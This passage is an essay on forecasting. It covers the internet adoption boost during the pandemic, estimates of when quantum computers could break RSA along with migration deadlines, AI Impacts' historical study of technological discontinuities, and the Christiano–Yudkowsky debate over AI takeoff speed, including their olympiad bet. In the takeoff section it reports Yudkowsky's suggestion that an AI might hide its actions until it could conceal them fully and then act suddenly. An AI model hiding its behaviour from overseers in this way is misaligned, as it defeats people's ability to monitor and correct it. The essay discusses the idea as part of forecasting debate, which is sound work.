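The share of people online rose by 6.2 percentage points in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with an average of 3.5 points a year over the previous four years. ITU called this a "COVID connectivity boost" and linked it to lockdowns, school closures and the need for online shopping, banking and news. By AI Impacts' method, the jump put internet use about nine months ahead of its earlier trend, far short of even a moderate discontinuity.

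The boost also did not last. In 2021 the share of people online worldwide was three points above the pre-pandemic curve, but by 2025 it was less than half a point above. The pandemic seems mostly to have sped up the arrival of people who would have come online within a few years anyway.

Satellite internet has had no visible effect on the totals. The share of people online has risen by only 2 to 2.4 percentage points each year since 2022, more slowly than before the pandemic. Few offline people live beyond the reach of a mobile network, though satellites can matter a great deal to a remote village. ITU counted 312 million people without a 3G signal or better in 2025, about 4% of the world's population. Connecting all of them at once would have raised the share online by less than it rose in 2020. Satellites could do more if they also made access cheaper for people who already have a signal.

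### What keeps the rest offline

Lack of coverage used to account for a much larger share of the people offline. In 2015, by ITU's count, 31% of the world's people had no 3G signal, which was about half of everyone offline. In 2026 only 3% had no 3G signal, while 24% were offline, so about seven in eight of the people who don't use the internet live where a suitable phone could connect.

For many of them the price is too high. The Broadband Commission wanted basic broadband in developing countries to cost no more than 2% of average income by 2025. Only about four in ten low- and middle-income economies met that target for either mobile or fixed service, according to ITU. IT-Online reports that the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, against 1.2% worldwide. Mobile data there is much more affordable than in 2014, when A4AI put the average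 price at 15.2% of income for a much smaller data allowance.

Comparing prices with average income also hides how many people cannot pay. In South Africa, according to A4AI, a plan priced at 1.5% of average income cost almost half the population between 7% and 15% of what they earned. Adding a $48 smartphone to the bill cut the number of people who could afford to connect by a fifth in almost all the countries A4AI studied.

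Skills and awareness matter too, though ITU's figures do not cleanly separate them from price, and many people face both obstacles. In the least developed countries, the largest barrier was that people did not know what the internet was, according to a 2021 report cited by the Broadband Commission. In Africa, 66% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, but only 36% of the population is online. Some of those phones can only make calls, so the gap does not measure missing skills, but it does show that owning a phone is not enough to get someone online.

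Universal access by 2030 looks very unlikely. To reach 95%, the share of people online would have to rise by almost five percentage points a year, which has happened only once since 2005, in the first year of the pandemic. ITU's *Connecting humanity action blueprint* (2025) puts the cost of connecting everyone by 2030 at $2.6–2.8 trillion. Infrastructure would cost $1.5–1.7 trillion, making phones and monthly plans affordable for five years $983 billion, training in digital skills $152 billion, and better regulation only $0.6 billion.

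More than half the money goes to infrastructure because ITU plans to give every home a reliable 20 megabits per second. Lack of a signal explains only about an eighth of the gap, however, and faster home connections, though worthwhile, are a different goal from getting people online at all. A government with a small budget could begin with training and cheaper data for people who already live within range of a signal. ITU estimates that training the 1.2 billion people who need basic digital skills and the 311 million who need more advanced ones would take about 6% of the total cost.

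## Forecasts of when quantum computers would break encryption

Forecasters track how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption and how large a machine engineers have built. They have no direct measure of partial success, like ITU's yearly count of progress towards universal internet access, because a machine with half the parts it needs does not break half a code. Both sizes can change gradually, yet the arrival of a machine large enough to break encryption could still come as a shock.

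### How a quantum computer would break a key

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, which can each be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Qubits can also share a joint state. In theory, 300 of them could store more information than there are particles in the known universe, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). But measuring them gives only a single 0 or 1 for each qubit. A useful quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do that for only a few kinds of problem.

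One of these is the problem behind RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a password first. An RSA public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from a 2048-bit number (617 digits) could take ordinary computers billions of years. Anyone who recovered them could read the messages encrypted with that key.

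In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor turned factoring into a problem that suits a quantum computer. To take 15 as an example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 squared is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can process a huge range of powers together and extract the cycle's length. A version of this method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much web traffic and most cryptocurrencies.

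Breaking a 2048-bit RSA key is a good test of a practical quantum computer. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and that anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers.

### Why the machine has to be so large

Heat, vibration and other interference easily disturb qubits, and roughly one operation in a thousand goes wrong. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that breaking one key takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, a basic logical step involving three qubits. At that error rate, the calculation would fail almost at once without error correction.

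Error correction spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares groups of physical qubits to find errors without reading the information. Adding qubits also adds errors, so the method works only if the hardware is fairly accurate.

The calculation in Gidney's design takes about nine runs of twelve hours, and each logical qubit is checked for errors a million times a second. With about 1,600 logical qubits, including spares, each run has about 70 trillion opportunities for an error. Gidney therefore aims for one error in every thousand trillion opportunities. To reach that rate, each idle logical qubit needs 430 physical qubits and each active one needs 1,352. With the area that prepares the Toffoli gates, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million.

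### The falling estimate

Six years earlier, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) had put the requirement at 20 million qubits. Gidney's later estimate is based on the same assumptions about hardware, so the twentyfold fall comes entirely from better methods. These include approximate arithmetic, which avoids holding the whole 2048-bit number in the machine, and denser storage for idle qubits. Much of the gain came from finding a way to run a smaller machine for longer, about five days instead of eight hours. The total number of qubit-hours therefore fell by only a third, from 160 million to 107 million.

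The 2026 estimates are lower still, but they assume hardware that nobody has built. In February a design called Pinnacle needed fewer than 100,000 qubits, and in March a design using neutral atoms needed about 10,000. *4,099 Qubits*, an article on PostQuantum.com, notes that only the 2019 and 2025 estimates are directly comparable. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, whereas Google's existing chips connect each to four, and that its error-correcting codes lack efficient decoders. They think a larger but simpler machine may be easier to build.

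Pappalardo and colleagues mostly work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops "cat qubits", in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. In October they estimated that 22,593 qubits would be enough if that error occurred in each qubit only about once a century. The error is far more frequent in existing cat qubits. If it occurred about once an hour, the design would need about 45,000 qubits.

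| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

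Gidney sees no way to cut the number tenfold again without changing the assumptions about hardware. That may hold for RSA, but Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, found a nearly twentyfold reduction for elliptic curves, which researchers had studied less. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so a quantum computer may well break them first, and anyone who waits for news of a broken RSA key could react too late.

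The team behind the elliptic-curve estimate, most of them at Google, also withheld the details of the attack. They published a mathematical proof that they had the key circuit, without revealing it. This kept the method from attackers for about three months at most, because an independent group openly published a construction requiring similar computing resources in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

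### The machines built so far

The number of qubits in the largest quantum computers has hardly changed. They had around 1,000 in early 2024, and in June 2026 *Quantum Horizon* (2026) still put the figure at 1,000 to 1,200. Engineers have made more progress on accuracy. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Helios, a 98-qubit machine from the company Quantinuum, stored information with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking. Google's Willow chip had 772 in comparable tests.

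The trend within the Helios experiment may matter more than the record. Errors fell by a factor of about twelve when the logical qubit grew from 7 physical qubits to 19, and again when it grew to 37. If that continued, nine more steps would reach the accuracy Gidney's design requires, with 469 physical qubits per logical qubit, close to Gidney's own figure for idle storage. But Helios uses trapped ions, whose basic operations are a hundred to a thousand times slower than those of superconducting circuits, according to Babbush and colleagues. At that speed, Gidney's five-day calculation would take well over a year.

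Calculating is also harder than storing. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that Helios had about 70 errors per million simple operations between two logical qubits. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced one of the largest error-corrected calculations so far, which used 70 logical qubits and 468 "T gates", the resource-intensive operations from which engineers build Toffoli gates. A single run of Gidney's design needs about twenty times as many logical qubits and more than a million times as many T gates. The gap in T gates is easier to close than its size suggests, because six steps at Helios's rate of improvement would cut errors by a factor of three million.

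Several companies expect to have much better machines by the end of the decade. Quantinuum (2026) expects to offer Apollo, a general-purpose error-corrected machine, by 2029. Microsoft also expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it first projected, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* Neither goal amounts to breaking RSA. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would give 100 very accurate logical qubits, which is roughly what known useful applications need, but breaking RSA-2048 needs about fourteen times as many logical qubits. Quantum computers could therefore become practical for chemistry or physics by 2030, contrary to the mid-2010s expectation, while RSA keys remain safe.

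Company roadmaps deserve some scepticism. Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024) reported that in early 2024 the start-up QuEra planned a 10,000-qubit machine for 2026. In June 2026 the largest machines had about an eighth as many qubits. QuEra's researchers had done better on logical qubits, working with Harvard and MIT on a system with up to 96.

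### How two gradual curves produce a sudden event

The table shows how long engineers would take to reach each estimate if the largest machine today has 1,200 qubits and they double that number at a steady rate.

| Qubits needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 9.6 years | 19.1 years |
| 100,000 | 6.4 years | 12.8 years |
| 22,593 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
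| 10,000 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years |

The calculation is only an illustration, since the recent doubling time has been much longer and each low estimate needs its own kind of hardware, but it shows why the date is so unstable. If the Pinnacle design works, its publication brought the meeting point more than three years closer under yearly doubling, although nobody had built anything. Progress on the two curves also multiplies, so a machine twice as large and a method that needs half the qubits together close a fourfold gap.

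People who watch only what quantum computers can break will get little warning. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports tests in which a public IBM machine factored only tiny numbers such as 15 and 21, which much smaller machines had factored two decades earlier. The paper concludes that fears of a near-term break are premature. That may be right, but the tests are weak evidence for it, because a machine without error correction can manage thousands of operations and breaking RSA takes billions. The largest number factored would therefore stay about the same even while error correction was improving quickly.

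The record could then rise very fast. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 1024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits, a 2048-bit key 1,399 and a 4096-bit key 2,692. A machine that can break a 1024-bit key would need about twice as many logical qubits to break a 2048-bit key, and longer keys would delay an attacker only briefly.

Babbush and colleagues call the arrival of a code-breaking quantum computer a "singular discontinuity" in digital security. It need not be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because neither curve has to jump. It would be a threshold effect, like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

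Pappalardo and colleagues propose using a quantum computer to break a 512-bit version of a related code as an earlier milestone, which would make progress towards breaking RSA easier to see. Ordinary computers can already break this version. A quantum computer would need 6,656 cat qubits and about 21 minutes to do so, and would use all the components of the full attack on RSA. If machines doubled in size every year, the milestone would give almost two years' warning of the full attack, provided whoever passed it announced it.

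### Dated forecasts and their record

No one is known to have built a machine that can break RSA-2048, so the mid-2010s expectation has held so far. In 2023, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein gave a 50% chance that a secret machine would be able to break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. Bernstein (2026) repeats this more worrying forecast. Neither date has arrived, and outsiders may never be able to score the first forecast, because the owner of a secret machine would have good reason not to reveal it.

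The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has published a survey of experts on when quantum computers would break encryption since 2019. The experts choose ranges of probability, so each edition gives a low and a high average. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) puts the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 19% to 34%. Its high average for the first five years is 14%. The high ten-year average had been 31% in 2023. In the next edition, from March 2026, the ten-year range was 28% to 49%, the highest in the survey's seven years, according to PostQuantum.com's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026).

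The ten-year probability should rise somewhat with each edition, because the period it covers ends later. In the 2024 figures, the probability rises by about four percentage points a year between the fifth year and the tenth, so the passing of a year may be enough to explain the rise from 31% to 34%. The next rise, of fifteen points, is too large to explain this way. The experts had become more pessimistic about the safety of encryption, and most of them probably answered before they could take the lower estimates of 2026 into account.

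The survey's latest edition had only 26 respondents, and Michele Mosca, who co-writes it, heads a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. None of its ten-year forecasts has come due, so nobody knows whether these experts forecast well. The state of the hardware alone makes a public break by 2030 look unlikely. But the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that a security official needs a stronger assurance than "unlikely", and has to ask whether anyone can be sure that no machine able to break encryption will exist in 2030.

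### Mosca's inequality and the official deadlines

Encrypted messages are at risk before anyone has a quantum computer, because an adversary can record them now and decrypt them later. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a rule Mosca proposed for deciding when to act. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, the move is already late.

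A hospital that must keep records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to replace its systems would be too late if the break came in 10 years, because X + Y is 25. The last records sent under the old encryption, in 2031, should stay secret until 2051, but an adversary could read them from 2036. Even if the hospital could change everything overnight, records it had already sent this year would be exposed for the last ten years that they should stay secret. With a five-year migration, the hospital would be on time only for data that stays sensitive for five years or less.

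For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, X is usually zero because a recorded signature contains no secret. The new system therefore only has to be ready before the break. But a device needs quantum-resistant signatures from the start if its maker cannot update the code that checks signatures and the device may still be in use when the break comes.

Governments have had trouble moving to quantum-resistant encryption quickly. NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, and Moody and colleagues write that a new standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years to spread fully through information systems. At that pace the work would finish between 2034 and 2044. Their November 2024 draft proposed to discourage encryption of RSA-2048's strength after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. This partly relaxed NIST's earlier plan, which was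 to forbid it from the start of 2031. Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but supports both dates because security should not depend on progress being slow.

In June 2026 the US government brought that schedule forward for its most important systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) orders agencies to use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining federal systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish switching to quantum-resistant methods in 2029.

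Each deadline depends on an assumption about when quantum computers will be able to break encryption, which can be worked out from Mosca's inequality. Data sent just before the deadline stays safe only if quantum computers cannot break its encryption until the data is no longer sensitive.

| Old encryption ends | Applies to | No break before, for 10-year secrets | No break before, for 25-year secrets |
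|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare | 2039 | 2054 |
| 2030 | Most important US federal systems | 2040 | 2055 |
| 2035 | Other US federal systems | 2045 | 2060 |

These dates look late for long-lived secrets when compared with the expert survey. If the chance of a break within ten years is 28% to 49%, a message sent today under the old encryption that must stay secret for ten years has about that chance of becoming readable too soon, assuming the machine's owner has recorded it. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop in *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that 2031 is "too late". The 2031 date is easier to defend for signatures, which don't need to be replaced years before a break. Agencies may struggle to meet even these deadlines, which NIST says "leave little margin".

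### The HAWK result

The deadlines also assume that the new schemes are secure. Researchers from Leiden University and elsewhere designed HAWK, a signature scheme, to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a future US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength and needs no quantum computer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published, PostQuantum.com reported that September.

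Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Designers can compensate with longer keys, but HAWK had appealed to people partly because it was compact and fast.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST reviews candidates to find such flaws before deployment. Human researchers had already produced a similar surprise in 2022, when two at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine. The HAWK attack, by contrast, took little expert labour. The model worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, and people mostly managed the project and checked computations, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). At that price, companies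 and governments could test every scheme they rely on, and attackers could test the same schemes.

AI may also help quantum computers break encryption sooner. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers have begun using AI to search for better error-correcting codes, which could reduce the number of qubits an attack requires. Forecasts based on the past pace of human research would miss both effects.

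One precaution is to combine an old scheme with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST permits such hybrids, although they make systems more complex and usually require a second migration. A hybrid protects against a flaw like HAWK's only until someone builds a quantum computer that can break the old scheme, because the new scheme is then the only protection.

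## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Internet use grew fairly smoothly even through a pandemic, but one technology is not enough to judge how common sudden jumps are. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The results give a rough base rate for sudden jumps in AI.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

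Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from image searches for graphs with sudden steps. Discover reported that the group also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for a measure with a usable record, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They had not started or had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

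Fitting the earlier trend was mostly a matter of judgement. At each new record, a researcher decided whether progress so far looked more linear or exponential, and chose the year in which the current trend began. The average rate since that year served as the earlier trend.

The main study, by AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It measures each discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. It found at least one discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 trends, and at least one of more than a hundred years in 15. Many of these occurred in trends whose earlier records were too sparse or erratic to extrapolate with confidence. Only 12 trends had a discontinuity of more than a hundred years that was also robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a clear trend. Ten events produced all of these robust discontinuities.

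| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
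| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Copper-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, thought much of the data was somewhat unreliable but expected the broad picture to hold. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), she wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if one or two entries in the list of ten changed, but would be if more than three did.

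### The *Great Eastern* and the atomic bomb

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons by the formula that shipbuilders then used for cargo capacity. That was about six times the 3,759 tons of the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, the Royal Navy's largest ship of the line up to then, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019). AI Impacts used the navy's record to represent all ships because it had no long record of the others. The navy's largest ships had grown by about 0.4% a year, and AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of that trend.

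That figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. Between 1804 and 1852 the navy's largest ships grew by about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the jump equals only about 210 years of growth. On a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, it equals 11 years. The hyperbola that fits the navy's ships reaches infinite size in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures length instead and gives 41 years, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

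The ship was a commercial failure. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. AI Impacts suspects that poor business sense, as well as new technology, contributed to the ship's size.

The atomic bomb was a much larger jump. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to nearly double it, less than two doublings, and the bomb added about eleven more at once.

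The atomic bomb may not have made explosive energy cheaper. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 2014 prices. The same energy cost $16,800 from an additional early atomic bomb, or $111,000 if development costs are spread across the first nine. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. But cost per ton mattered far less in August 1945 than the ability to destroy a city with one aircraft.

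### What the jumps had in common

In both cases the jump was in a physical feature, size or power by weight, and value for money did not clearly improve. This pattern was common. Sixteen of the study's trends tracked features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six others tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean, and they averaged only 0.3. Both averages include the less robust jumps, and the second is based on only six trends.

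AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress in whatever people care about most tends to be gradual because they search hard for improvements and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. It gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullets might suddenly get much faster, but buyers would get little more for their money.

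Four of the ten events were faster ways across the Atlantic. A technology's speed counts here only once it can cover the whole distance. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had had enough range. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept improving until one could make the crossing, and the first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in crossing speed when missiles gained enough range in 1957.

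A narrow measure can also exaggerate a jump. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern resembles what happened to AI in 2024, when a jump worth about ten months of progress came with a much steeper trend.

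### The base-rate argument

AI Impacts has used the history of technology to argue against expecting a large jump around the arrival of general AI. Applied to 2030, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology.
2. AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter.
3. A large jump in AI by 2030 is therefore unlikely.

The frequency of jumps depends on whether they are counted per trend, per year or per data point. Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but many of the records run for centuries. The average chance of such a jump in any one trend is about 0.1% per year, or roughly 0.4% over the four years to the end of 2030. Grace also found that about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If an AI measure gains a new data point every two months, it will have 24 new points by the end of 2030, and at that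 rate the chance of at least one such jump is 29%.

The higher figure is probably much too high, because AI developers release new models so often that most records are small steps. Even at the lower figure of 0.4%, a government watching a hundred unrelated measures has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one jump. Neither figure includes jumps of two or three years, which could matter a great deal in AI.

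AI Impacts' sample probably makes jumps look too common, because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. It describes its totals as a loose upper bound. Sempere makes the same point about the *Great Eastern*, which came to his attention because it was surprising. He suggests finding cases by working through a list of branches of engineering instead.

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts found no jump in US deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and it put Eli Whitney's cotton gin only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, based on uncertain data. The researchers also found many jumps where they were not particularly looking for them. When AI Impacts set out the base-rate argument, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 Grace thought large jumps were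 more common than she had believed, though still not very common. The argument's first premise, that large jumps are rare, seems sound for broad measures, but the exact rate is very uncertain.

The second premise is weaker. The study included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. But the image-recognition data covered only two years before the neural network AlexNet beat the trend in 2012. More importantly, none of the technologies in the study could do the research needed to improve itself. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but ordinary feedback loops may be a poor guide to one in which AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

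Such a loop would first appear as a change of slope, and the base rate for jumps does not apply to changes of slope. The slope changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, slightly more than the 12 that had large, robust jumps. The argument is therefore good reason to doubt that AI's overall usefulness will leap ahead by decades, but much weaker reason to doubt that the trend will steepen or that AI will suddenly gain one dangerous skill.

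### Christiano's case for a gradual transition

Christiano (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of general AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as general AI itself.

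The profit motive makes a gradual transition more likely. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would merely transform it, and collected six months of enormous profits. Christiano therefore expected AI to have a large effect sooner than people who predict a sudden transition do. He still gave a fast transition about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

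### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning and to kill everyone. In September 2021 he answered Christiano's essay almost line by line, and the transcript was published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection made only small changes to an ape's brain, for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet humans can also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that a small change in design can sometimes produce a very large gain in general ability. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his description of a machine that becomes "far more powerful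 once the last gear is added".

Christiano had anticipated this objection. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that abilities nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. The AI Impacts study gives this some support, since features jumped far more often than measures close to a product's purpose. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets groups share what they learn.

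Yudkowsky accepted that AI might develop differently from the human brain, but denied that this made gradual progress the natural assumption. Human evolution shows that a sudden leap is possible, but a single case gives little idea of how likely one is in AI.

His other main argument was that a technology may need one last insight before it works at all. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. None of the Wright brothers' prototypes flew at a fifth of the final speed. Earlier Go programs had used most of the techniques in DeepMind's AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's play was far above the trend.

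Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. A tiny change in the pile can raise the 999 to 1,001, and the million then grows to about 22 billion. Grace notes that this sudden change is unrelated to the jump in explosive power in 1945, which came from the far greater energy in atomic nuclei. The bomb's place among the ten large jumps is therefore no evidence that AI will behave like a pile.

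The history of the aeroplane partly supports both men, because it shows that crossing a technical threshold need not change the world immediately. The Wrights did cross a threshold in 1903, as Yudkowsky says, but it took sixteen more years of improvement before anyone could fly the Atlantic non-stop.

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of point that slow adoption could hide the danger. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so output might stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. An AI might also wait to act until it could hide everything it was doing, rather than only 95% of it. People would then see a sudden change in behaviour, even if the AI's abilities had grown smoothly.

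### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky kept looking for evidence that would distinguish between their views. According to the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky argued in November 2021 that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI. They had trouble finding anything to bet on because many of their disagreements were about events shortly before the end of the world.

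Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at more than 16%.

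In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI used an experimental language model that it had not built specially for the olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the model followed the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

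Yudkowsky's forecast was better because he gave an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano did, but both men thought it unlikely. By the usual rule for comparing forecasts, the gold doubles the weight of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won, the relative weight of Christiano's view would have risen by about a tenth. Christiano later agreed that people need not change their views that much, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

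Christiano had also said in advance that gold would raise his probability of a sudden transition from 30% to 50%, and lead him to think powerful AI by 2040 more likely. But he thought the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in fields that attract heavy investment. Little money had gone into proving theorems by machine, and there was almost no trend to extend.

The details of the result are not evidence of a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found that the five solved problems were all easier than the hardest one DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved in 2024, and that solving them needed no new capabilities. Neither company's model solved the one hard problem.

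A slightly worse system had also come first, which fits Christiano's argument. In 2024 DeepMind's specialised systems solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Christiano was wrong about how soon gold would come, but progress towards it was fairly gradual. It was also quick, so anyone who waited for silver before preparing for gold had only a year.

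## What researchers and forecasters predicted, and how they scored

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on a single question, which neither had studied closely. Surveys and forecasting tournaments put many questions to many people, so they give a better idea of the accuracy of informed people's predictions about AI progress. The longest-running surveys are those Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

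### Four surveys of AI researchers

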